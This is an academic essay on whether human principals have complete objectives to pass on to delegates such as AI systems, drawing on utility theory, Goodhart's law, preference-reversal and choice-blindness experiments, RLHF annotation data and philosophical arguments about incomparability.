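# Do human principals have a complete objective to pass on?

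## What would it mean to have a complete objective?

In delegation, one party (the principal) has another (the delegate) carry out a task on the principal's behalf. The delegate may be an employee, a contractor or an AI system. Much of the writing on how delegation goes wrong, in both economics and AI research, assumes that the principal has an objective, meaning something that ranks outcomes as better or worse, and that the difficulty lies in communicating it to the delegate. Separate work in psychology, economics and philosophy casts doubt on whether people have objectives that rank every outcome. If they do not, some failures of delegation have causes other than poor communication.

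Suppose the director of a charitable foundation asks an AI agent to divide ten million dollars between health and education. She tells it that both causes matter and that it should do as much good as it can. The agent can fund a health plan, which puts eight million into rural clinics and two million into schools, or an education plan with the amounts reversed. Her instructions don't determine which plan to choose. She may have a view that she forgot to mention, or she may not have one.

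### Preferences and utility functions

Decision theorists describe an objective with a preference relation. A ≽ B means that the director regards A as at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and she is indifferent when both hold. Indifference in this sense is a positive judgement that the two options are exactly equal.

A principal's preferences are complete over a set of options if, for any A and B in the set, she considers A at least as good as B (A ≽ B) or B at least as good as A (B ≽ A). A is then better than B, worse than B or exactly as good as B. A gap is a pair for which none of the three holds. Her preferences are transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C.

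A utility function assigns a number to each option, so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the result that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness is necessary because, of any two real numbers, either one is greater or they are equal. Anyone who writes down a single utility function for the director therefore assumes that, between any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent.

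Numbers of this kind give only an order. A delegate who acts under uncertainty also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to obtain this from preferences over lotteries. Suppose the director ranks a vaccination drive above new clinics, and new clinics above a school-building programme. She can choose between the clinics for certain and a lottery that yields vaccination with probability p and schools otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 3/4, then a scale with schools at 0 and vaccination at 1 puts the clinics at 3/4, which is the lottery's expected utility. On a scale from 1 to 5, which changes only the zero and the unit, the clinics would be at 4.

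Their theorem generalises the procedure. It concerns preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes, and it has four conditions:

- completeness;
- transitivity;
- continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B;
- independence: if B is at least as good as A, then putting B in A's place within a larger lottery does not make that lottery worse.

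A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the person always favours the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thus assumed completeness rather than deriving it. They conceded that one may doubt whether a person can always decide between two alternatives. They said a theory without the assumption was possible but more complicated, and they did not develop one. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) calls completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as an ideal. In one of Aumann's examples, someone may prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, prefer the lottery when the odds are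 reversed, and decline to fix the break-even point any more precisely. Likewise, in the lottery procedure, the director may have no exact value of p at which clinics and lottery are equal, only a range within which she can report neither a preference nor indifference.

The seriousness of the doubt depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preference with choice. On that view, completeness holds automatically as long as the person must choose something, because the director counts as preferring whichever plan she signs. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat preference as a judgement that explains choice, which makes her signature much weaker evidence that she prefers the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example very close to the director's choice, comparing two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty.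 It is not obvious that she must have a ranking of these outcomes, even if she is about to pay for one of them. Whether rationality requires her to form one is also disputed.

### What remains without completeness

Much of utility theory still holds without completeness. Aumann looked for a utility function that works in one direction only. If the director prefers A to B, then u(A) > u(B), and if she is indifferent the numbers are equal, but a higher number does not imply a preference. (One of his theorems was false as stated. Aumann (1964), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction*, showed that it holds under stronger conditions, such as when a finite number of linear functions defines the ordering.) Nobody can work back from such a function to her preferences, because options she cannot compare also get numbers, and a higher number may mean either that she prefers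 one option or that she cannot compare the two.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, avoid the loss by using a set of utility functions in place of one. They keep transitivity, independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. As they prove in a 2002 draft of the paper, preferences over lotteries then meet these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

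p ≽ q if and only if the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every u in U.

The proof covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) link back to the classical theorem by adding that such preferences are complete if and only if a single function can replace the whole set. They credit Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells with a parallel result. The preferences resemble those of a committee that acts only by unanimity, which has firm collective preferences wherever its members agree and none where they differ.

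Three plans and two functions illustrate this. The plans are the health plan, the education plan, and a trimmed health plan, which is identical to the health plan except that a consultant's fee leaves slightly less for clinics. The function u gives more weight to health, and v gives more weight to education. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Plan | u | v | Equal mix of u and v |
|---|---|---|---|
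| Health plan | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Trimmed health plan | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Education plan | 5 | 9 | 7 |

If u and v together represent the director's preferences, she prefers the health plan to the trimmed one because it is higher on both. She has no preference between the health plan and the education plan, which is higher on v and lower on u, but she isn't indifferent between them either. If she were, transitivity would require her to prefer the education plan to the trimmed health plan, and she doesn't, because the trimmed plan is still higher on u, by 9 to 5. The practical test for a gap is to make one option slightly worse, which would give her a preference if the two were exactly tied but leaves her without one if there is a gap.

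She can have firm views about risk despite the gaps in her preferences. A coin toss between the health plan and the education plan has an expected value of 7.5 on u and 6.5 on v. A balanced plan worth 8 on u and 7 on v is better on both, so she prefers it to the coin toss, even though she does not rank it against either plan on its own.

An admissible completion is a complete ranking, or a utility function, that respects every preference she has and fills in the missing ones. We can build completions by mixing u and v. With a weight of a on u and 1 − a on v, the health plan scores 4 + 6a, the trimmed plan 3 + 6a and the education plan 9 − 4a. The education plan comes first when a is below 0.5, ties with the health plan at 0.5, falls between the two health plans from 0.5 to 0.6, ties with the trimmed plan at 0.6, and comes last above 0.6. Every ranking that keeps the health plan above its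 trimmed version appears at some weight. Over lotteries, weights of 0 and 1 are not admissible. With a = 1, for example, two lotteries that differ only on v would tie, even though she prefers one of them. A statement is determinate if it is true on every admissible completion. It is determinate that the health plan beats the trimmed plan, but not that it beats the education plan.

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. Adding the equal mix of u and v to the set changes none of the director's preferences, because any option that is higher on both functions is also higher on any mixture of them. The 2002 draft gives the general result that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same larger family through non-negative weights, added constants and limits. So there is no fact about how many utility functions she has, only about how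 far apart the extreme ones are.

The same draft proves that, under these conditions, a continuous one-way utility function always exists and can be built by adding up suitably scaled members of the set. A delegate can therefore always pick a completion and maximise it without contradicting any of the director's preferences. Incompleteness still matters, because maximising one completion leads to one of the options that nothing else beats, whereas the full set of functions identifies all of them, here both the health plan and the education plan. The choice between the two depends on the weight, which the director did not supply.

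### Five claims about a missing objective

People who say that a principal "doesn't really know what she wants" may be making any of five different claims, only some of which deny that she has a complete objective to pass on.

| Claim | In the director's case | Is there a full objective to pass on? |
|---|---|---|
| The objective exists but is unstated | She ranks the education plan higher and left this out of the brief | Yes |
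| It exists but its holder does not know it | She has a ranking that she has not yet discovered | Yes |
| It has gaps | She ranks the two health plans against each other, and neither against the education plan | No |
| It is inconsistent or changes with the asking | She favours health when the question mentions deaths and education when it mentions opportunity | No single one |
| Several objectives fit her equally well | Her past grants are compatible with u and with v | Only if some further fact about her favours one |

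A director has no single complete ranking if her verdicts have gaps, meaning she has no verdict on some comparisons, or if they are inconsistent, meaning they conflict with each other. Gaps can exist even when all the verdicts she does give are consistent. Experiments on how answers shift with the wording of a question are therefore mainly evidence about inconsistency, and they support the existence of gaps only with further argument.

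The hardest cases to tell apart are a gap in the objective and a complete objective that the evidence doesn't settle. Danan and colleagues give both as reasons to drop the completeness assumption, since individuals may be intrinsically indecisive or may have complete preferences that an observer can identify only in part. A set of utility functions can represent either an indecisive director's preferences or an observer's uncertainty about which single function is hers. A delegate that has inferred u and v from her past grants still doesn't know which case it faces. More questions would narrow the set if her preferences were complete, but if she were indecisive they could narrow it only if she made up her mind while answering. If no fact about her would favour one function over the other, saying that several objectives fit her equally well amounts to denying that she has a complete one.

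Whether a person has a complete objective can change over time. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum post on AI safety, separates the hypothesis that utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences from the hypothesis that a given person's values would converge on some utility function after enough reflection. The first can be true even if the second is false. The director might have a gap in her objective today that reflection would close, so she could lack a complete objective now and still acquire one.

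In the discussion below that post, one participant suggests that approximating inconsistent preferences with a utility function may not lose much, since nobody could satisfy them perfectly anyway. Another replies with the example of a parent who loves his children and likes chocolate. His liking for chocolate hardly varies, while he is sometimes too annoyed with his children to want them around. But he still wants an AI to give the children priority. The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, because an approximation needs some rule for deciding which inconsistencies to smooth away, and the steadiness of a preference is by itself a poor guide to its importance.

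### Goodhart's law and the assumption of a full objective

The director cannot observe "good done", so she will probably hand her delegate a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as clinic visits or test scores. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to come apart from what it stood for when someone optimises it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds:

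- Regressional: choosing the proposals with the highest scores also selects for errors in the scores, so the winners tend to be less good than they look.
- Extremal: very high scores may occur only in unusual conditions, such as schools that teach nothing except the test, where the familiar link between score and learning no longer holds.
- Causal: an intervention can raise the proxy without raising the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades.
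- Adversarial: other parties with aims of their own, for example grantees who know the formula, exploit the proxy.

All four definitions compare the proxy with a true goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model that goal as a function G from states of the world to real numbers. In the simplest regressional case, M = G + noise, where M is the proxy. They assume that the regulator, their term for whoever does the optimising, has incomplete knowledge and so must act on M. G itself is complete by assumption, because it assigns every state a real number and therefore ranks every pair of states.

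The assumption that a complete objective exists is easy to miss in informal discussion. *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) discusses machines whose parts may pursue goals of their own. In a comment on the post, nostalgebraist asked whether the problem covered every instance of Goodhart's law in the design of such systems, or only those with highly intelligent parts. The commenter observed that people doing ordinary machine-learning work worry about a mismatch between the training measure and their "true goals", but can usually limit the damage easily. David Manheim replied that the discussion explicitly assumed that "we can't pass the full objective function to the subsystem", and that the difficulty arises whether the subsystem is clever or dumb. He added that the regressional form of Goodhart's law has a known statistical remedy, but only once the goal is well defined.

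The two disagree about how serious the problem is, but both assume that somebody already holds the objective and only has to transmit it, as the phrases "true goals" and "the full objective function" imply. This assumption may be harmless in the post's setting, because the larger system is a machine and its designers can give it an objective function. It is much less safe when the principal is a person. Manheim came close to this point elsewhere in the same discussion, when he objected that economic models of principals and agents assume that the goal can be formalised as a good metric. However, a goal can be hard to formalise because it is too rich for any metric or because parts of it do not exist, and he did not distinguish between these explanations.

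A poorly conveyed objective and an incomplete one call for different remedies. If the director has a complete ranking that her brief failed to convey, then a longer brief, more worked examples or a more patient interview will help the delegate understand it better. If she has not ranked the health plan against the education plan, she can still write a longer brief, but she will be deciding how to rank them as she writes it.

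## Do people have settled preferences before they are asked?

If the foundation's director already had a complete ranking of her options, she would put the health and education plans in the same order however the question was worded. She may instead form a preference while answering, which psychologists call a constructed preference. For more than fifty years, researchers have tried to tell these cases apart, mostly by asking the same people about the same options in different ways.

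### Choosing and pricing

In the best-known test, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971, *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*) paired a safer bet with a riskier one of roughly the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Participants chose one bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. If both answers come from a single utility function, people should ask a higher selling price for the bet they choose.

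In the first experiment, 173 male students made imaginary choices between pairs of bets and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that 127 of them (73 per cent) reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safer bet, asking more for the riskier bet they had turned down. Reversals in the other direction were rare, and 83 per cent of the students never made one. The students did not seem to regard the bets as equally good. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and their ratings for choices of the safer bet averaged 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they stayed consistent.

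Random slips would cause some reversals even if everyone had a stored ranking. To test this explanation, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a proportion p of true preferences favour the safer bet, that the same preference governs both tasks, and that people misreport it at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let a be the share of responses in which choice and price both favour the safer bet, and d the share in which both favour the riskier one. Let b be the share in which people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, and c the share in which they do the opposite. The model then implies

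p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left-hand side cannot exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. The paper's three experiments gave values between about 0.27 and 0.32, so no value of p fits. The model comes closest when p is one half, but then b and c should be equal whatever the error rates. In the first experiment, b was 42.5 per cent and c was 3.1 per cent.

That result rules out only a simple kind of noise, in which people make errors equally often whichever bet they prefer. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals as the combined effect of response mode and random choice, so noise may still account for part of the pattern.

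The second experiment gave some indication of why people's choices and prices disagree. Participants gave buying prices instead of selling prices, and there were 49 pairs of bets. When the riskier bet carried the larger possible loss, more people chose the safer bet, but the size of the losses made no such difference to prices. The ratio between the two prizes correlated at 0.55 with the number of people who priced the riskier bet higher, but at −0.03 with the number who chose the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down too little, whereas they have no such starting point when choosing between two bets. Reversals were less frequent with buying prices, but 46 of the 66 participants still made proportionately more of the predicted kind than of the other.

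Only 14 students took part in the third experiment, but they played the bets for real money, made every decision three times and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. Six always reversed when they had chosen the safer bet, and five sometimes did. The experimenter then interviewed these eleven and pressed them to reconcile their answers. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion. Three did so only after seeing how someone could take their points by repeatedly trading the two bets with them. Two refused to change their answers, insisting that both reflected their true feelings.

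Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern outside the laboratory, among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Economists still suspected weak incentives or a misunderstanding of the task. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, designed experiments to rule out such explanations, and the reversals persisted. Among participants who had chosen the safer bet, 56 per cent of responses were reversals when nothing depended on the decisions, and 70 per cent when real money did. Money clearly didn't remove the effect, but the higher rate is weaker evidence than it seems that money strengthened it, because the rate leaves out everyone who chose the riskier bet and so depends on who remains.

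Similarly, the director might choose the health plan in a direct comparison but name a larger sum for the education plan when asked what each is worth. Her delegate would then have two orderings and no obvious reason to treat either as the real one. Her preferences would be inconsistent, but that would not by itself show a gap in them.

### Arbitrary starting points

The amount people will pay for something can also depend on an unrelated number. In a 2003 paper on what they called "coherent arbitrariness", Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of these decisions led to real purchases. Students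 with numbers in the upper half were willing to pay 57 to 107 per cent more than the others, depending on the product. The 20 per cent of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the 20 per cent with the lowest offered $16.

The same students compared similar goods sensibly. Nearly all of them valued the finer of two wines above the ordinary one, although the general level of their prices depended heavily on an irrelevant number.

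The director is in a similar position. She firmly prefers the full health plan to its trimmed version but has no fixed weight for health against education. The students seem to have had firm rankings within a type of good but no fixed rate of exchange between those goods and money. An arbitrary number then set the rate, and their later answers followed from it. A delegate who saw only the later answers would find the principal consistent and could easily mistake the accidental starting point for part of her objective.

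Researchers dispute the size of the effect. Ariely and colleagues also paid people to listen to unpleasant sounds, and found that people demanded more money when the initial price was 50 cents than when it was 10 cents. When Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of these experiments in a 2014 paper, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis had already found only weak anchoring in related experiments published in 2012. Irrelevant numbers can therefore affect valuations, but the large effect found for the keyboard is a poor guide to how much they usually do.

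### Swapped choices

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues tested whether people would notice if someone replaced their choice. Their 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive one. On a few trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked that face. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials. In the rest, they usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had. Johansson's group called the effect choice blindness.

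Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to data of the kind that AI companies use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people pick the better of two answers from an AI model, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their picks, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models usually give each answer a number r and set the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

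P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Like any single utility function, r implies a complete ranking, and the formula adds noise to it. A predicted probability of one half could mean that the annotator considers the two answers equally good, or that she has no ranking of them.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public RLHF dataset. In four of the 20 trials, when participants had to explain their choice in writing, the page showed the answer they had rejected and labelled it as their choice. Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps.

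In one case, a participant picked an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed an answer that described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised that answer for its specific and accurate information.

Participants who missed a swap may still have had a preference when they chose. Wu also classified the reasons people gave. In 34.5 per cent of swapped trials, the reason matched the participant's original answer, even though they raised no objection. Some of these participants apparently remembered what they had liked and overlooked the change on the page. In 21 per cent, the reason matched the substituted answer, and these were the only trials in which people clearly adopted reasons for an option they had rejected. In another 35.5 per cent, the reason was too vague to match either answer.

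The design probably made swaps easy to miss. The page with the substituted answer had no "A" or "B" label and did not show the other answer, whereas many professional systems show both. AI models classified the written reasons, though Wu reports a manual check of the classifications by content. The 200 trials are also less informative than 200 independent trials would be, because each person contributed four.

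The more serious limitation for RLHF is that annotation systems normally record a choice before anyone could swap it, so the 91 per cent of swaps that went unnoticed is not an estimate of how many recorded preferences are wrong. Testing whether the original choices were stable would require asking participants to make them again, which Wu leaves to future work.

Wu's separate experiments with reward models suggest that unstable preferences could escape notice. When Wu reversed a random 10 per cent of the preferences in the training data, the models' accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet the average difference between their scores for preferred and rejected answers, which provides the signal for further training, halved once Wu had reversed 16 per cent of the preferences for a small model and 33 per cent for a larger one. Reversing the closest comparisons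 did much more damage than reversing the same number of clear ones. If annotators construct their preferences mainly in close cases, the usual accuracy test may do little to reveal the problem. Repeated ratings are more direct evidence of how often annotators construct their preferences.

### Unstable ratings

Survey researchers faced this problem long before RLHF. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions correlated only weakly across interviews. He proposed that some of them answered without having an opinion, and later researchers called such answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could explain much of the instability. Once he corrected for measurement error, the underlying opinions looked considerably more stable.

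Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF data contain non-attitudes too. They searched two public datasets for annotators who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, where people rate conversations with AI models, they found 44 cases in which an annotator saw the same prompt and the same answer from the same model again and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

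Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the material gave people no plausible basis for a preference. They attributed 14 to constructed preferences, because the answer had merits and faults that someone might weigh differently each time. Four looked like errors in doing the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. These labels depend on the researchers' judgement of the content, and the researchers acknowledge that a missing attitude and a very unstable one can produce the same scores. The proportions also don't show how common non-attitudes are overall, because the analysis started from ratings selected for being inconsistent.

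The paper's estimates of how common the inconsistencies are differ widely. It finds 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (about 20 per cent) in its main analysis of PRISM, but 24,138 out of 43,933 (about 55 per cent) in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold. Whatever explains the difference, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rate how harmful a request to an AI system is. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording. In 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons, the same annotator's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated one request for a way to override a reactor's safety systems 100 and the other 0. But in 70.8 per cent of comparisons the ratings were within 15 points of each other, as were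 89 per cent of those for an innocuous pair about Goldman Sachs executives. Most ratings therefore changed little with the wording, though they were much more stable on some topics than on others.

As their most prominent result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. To measure consistency, they divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a type of harm by the variance of randomly chosen ratings by the same person. A ratio near 1 means that ratings within a type of harm vary as much as that person's ratings in general, and a lower ratio suggests a more structured view. Annotators with ratios below the median rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it.

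In the simulation behind this claim, described in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above the midpoint of the scale. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The appendix does not explain how these counts lead to 18.6 per cent. That figure may combine both kinds of filtering, since 17 changes would be about 11 per cent of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, and the two counts together would be just under 19 per cent.

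The ratio is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency. Requests about the same type of harm may be mild or extreme, so an annotator who distinguishes carefully between them will give more variable ratings than one who treats them all alike. The simulation is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects the verdict, but much weaker evidence that the excluded annotators had no real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

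### Tests that let people decline to rank

All the experiments so far required everyone to answer. A person with a gap between two bets still had to pick one, and an annotator with no view of a greeting still had to score it. To detect gaps directly, an experiment has to offer an alternative to ranking and distinguish gaps from indifference. Asking people whether they care is not enough, because "I don't mind" could mean either.

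In *Are Preferences Complete?* (2006), Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let participants postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure payment at a small cost. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay, since she could take either option now, and neither does someone with a firm preference, unless she expects to change her mind. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found enough costly postponement to conclude that preferences over lotteries were significantly incomplete.

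People may instead pay to postpone because they expect to find out which option they prefer, as someone might leave a restaurant booking open until she knows how hungry she will be. They might have a complete ranking for each situation and only not know which situation they will be in. The experiment separates indecision from indifference, but it may not separate indecision from a preference that people have not yet discovered.

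Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl used randomisation instead of delay in *Revealed Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2019). Participants repeatedly compared a bet with unknown odds against bets with known odds that improved step by step. They could choose either bet or leave the decision to a random device.

Suppose a participant is exactly indifferent between the bet with unknown odds and a known 45 per cent chance of the same prize. She may be happy to randomise between them, but she should strictly prefer a known 50 per cent chance and take it. If she randomises at 40, 45, 50 and 55 per cent, ordinary indifference can't be the reason. This is the same test as with the trimmed health plan. Cettolin and Riedl found that many participants randomised over a range of odds.

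Here too, a complete preference could produce the same behaviour. Someone may like randomising, perhaps because it spreads the risk between known and unknown odds. The paper's subtitle mentions preferences for randomisation alongside incomplete preferences. To rule this explanation out, an experimenter would need evidence that the participant chose the random device to avoid ranking the bets, not because they considered it a better bet.

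These two studies are more relevant to gaps in preferences than any number of reversals, because they let people respond without ranking the options. Both used simple gambles for small sums. If people leave gaps there, a complete ranking of rural clinics and schools would be surprising, although neither study tested choices of that kind.

### Evidence for stable preferences

People often look much more orderly when every decision has the same form. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 decisions each. In each decision, participants divided a budget between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed from one decision to the next. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one. A person contradicts herself if, for example, she chooses one division when she could have had a second one more cheaply, and later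 chooses the second when the first was cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved in the 1960s that if a finite set of such choices contains no contradictions, direct or indirect, some well-behaved utility function fits all of them.

Choi and colleagues measured how far they would have to shrink a person's budgets to remove all the contradictions in that person's choices. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the average was about 0.88, compared with roughly 0.6 for simulated people choosing at random. More consistent participants also tended to have more household wealth. These results would be hard to explain if people made up a new preference for every decision.

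These results still don't establish that people have complete objectives. All 25 decisions used the same kind of screen, so the test could not detect differences between response modes, such as the one between choosing and pricing. It also required a decision every time, so someone who could not rank the options might always divide the money equally and get a perfect score. The results suggest that people handle this kind of task in a stable way, which may come from a ranking or from a rule they use in place of one.

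Charles Plott, one of the economists who had confirmed the reversals, later offered a more general defence of stable preferences. According to his discovered-preference hypothesis, published in 1996, people already have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. In his account, their early answers are impulsive and depend on how the question is framed, but with experience they come to act on their underlying preferences.

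Some of the evidence on reversals fits this account. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, varied the incentives, repetition and feedback in market and non-market settings. When participants set prices in repeated auctions, the usual asymmetry between the two kinds of reversal largely disappeared. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews also fit it, since nine of the eleven people the experimenter confronted changed at least one answer. But the experimenter openly pressed them to be consistent, and a person can make two answers agree without discovering which was right.

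Consistency after practice may also come from the practice itself. Suppose the director settles on a rate of exchange between clinics and schools after watching what other foundations pay. She may have discovered her own rate or adopted theirs. If people discover preferences, they should converge on the same values from different starting points and under different kinds of feedback, whereas if feedback shapes their preferences, different feedback should leave them with different values. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found signs of shaping in experimental markets in 2003, as people's bids moved towards the prices they had observed. Ariely and colleagues found that bids for listening to the unpleasant sounds converged within groups, but groups that had started with a higher price stayed higher. (Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make the related argument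 that AI systems change their users' preferences through repeated interaction.)

Plott's hypothesis is most plausible where people can make the same decision many times and see the result each time. The director may divide ten million dollars only once, and she will never see the results of the plan she rejected. Even if experience reveals stable preferences in auctions, she may not get enough of it to discover her own.

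### Noise, construction and gaps

The three main explanations make different predictions, at least when people take more than one kind of test.

| Test | Noise around a stored ranking | Ranking built on the spot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question twice | Occasional slips, mostly between options that are nearly tied | Similar answers if the same features stand out both times | Answers may vary, even after a small change to one option |
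| Choosing and then pricing | No large shift in one direction | A shift towards whatever the task makes prominent | The same shift, but only where the person has no ranking |
| A chance to postpone or randomise | Little use except near a tie | Little use if an answer comes readily | Use across a range of options |

The asymmetry in the betting experiments is strong evidence that noise alone doesn't explain the results. It is also unlikely that people construct every preference on the spot, since their budget choices are consistent, they rank the two wines almost unanimously, and many of their ratings hold when the wording changes. The evidence best fits the view that people have firm preferences about some comparisons and construct answers to others, often influenced by the question.

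Constructed preferences and gaps in preferences are much harder to separate, because they may be two stages of the same event. The director could have a gap on Monday, form a preference during an interview on Tuesday and act on it consistently from then on. Her later consistency would be real, but it would be little evidence of whether she had a preference on Monday. Delay and randomisation can show that she has not settled a comparison, but not whether she has a ranking still to find or none at all. Some philosophers would deny that this is always a real difference.

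Her delegate could still learn something by combining the tests. It could ask her to choose between the plans and, some days later, ask how much she would give for each, then improve one plan slightly and offer to wait. If her answers agreed, it would have reason to treat her preference as settled for present purposes. If her ranking depended on the question, the small improvement made no difference to her choice, and she still wanted to wait, the delegate could not learn which plan she preferred by recording any one answer more precisely.

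## Is a gap ignorance of what we want, or is there nothing to know?

Experiments can't easily show whether the director has a ranking she hasn't found or has no ranking at all. Philosophers have tried to settle the question by argument, often using choices between careers as examples. They also disagree about whether a rational person may leave options unranked.

### The small-improvement argument

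Suppose a graduate is choosing between law and graphic design, two careers the philosopher Ruth Chang mentions in *Human in the Loop!*. Law pays more, design would interest her more, and after long thought neither seems better to her overall. The law firm then raises its offer by $500 a year. She would rather have the law job with the raise than without it, but she is no closer to choosing between law and design.

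Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the argument that Chang draws from such cases. Applied to the graduate, it runs as follows:

1. Law is neither better nor worse than design.
2. Law with the raise is better than law without it.
3. Law with the raise is not better than design.
4. If law and design were equally good, law with the raise would be better than design. So they are not equally good.
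5. Therefore law is not better than design, worse than it or equal to it.

Step 4 assumes that anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. Someone who wants to keep completeness could deny this and say that the careers are equal after all. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent within each neighbouring pair and still prefers three lumps to one. Her preferences are complete but not transitive. The small-improvement argument therefore shows that either completeness or transitivity fails, without showing which. A single utility function requires both, so it is ruled out either way. (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment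 arguments*, identify three versions of the argument and derive the exact conditions under which they reveal incompleteness.)

Most of the dispute is about step 3, because law with the raise might be better even though the graduate can't say so.

### Ignorance and vagueness

The graduate may not know which career is better. The legal philosopher Donald Regan defended this view in 1989, in response to Joseph Raz. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, defines such views as holding that one option is always better or the two are equal, but people often don't know which. Suppose law becomes the better career at a salary of exactly $91,300, and the graduate can tell only that the figure lies between $70,000 and $110,000. A $500 raise will hardly ever settle the matter for her, even though there is a right answer at every salary. If this is her situation, she has no grounds for step 3.

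Chang replies with a case in which the chooser seems to know everything relevant. Someone has tasted both an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and all that matters is which tastes better to her. She finds neither tastier, and adding whipped cream improves the pie without making it tastier than the sorbet. As Goodman reports the argument, the chooser has authority over her own tastes, so ignorance can't explain her difficulty.

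The reply is strong against the idea that she lacks information about the desserts, but weaker against the idea that she can't judge her own reactions precisely. The choice-blindness and betting experiments make it plausible that she may know how each dessert tastes without knowing exactly how much she likes it. But they don't show that an exact comparison exists, and a defender of the ignorance view needs some reason to believe that it does.

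Even if Regan is right, it matters whether the missing ranking is of value or of the principal's own preferences. The director told her delegate to do as much good as it could. If the facts about what is good rank every pair of plans, her instruction refers to a complete ranking that she could not state herself, and a delegate who knew more about those facts could follow the instruction better than she could. But if she meant the good as she sees it, a complete ranking of value would not fill the gaps in her own view.

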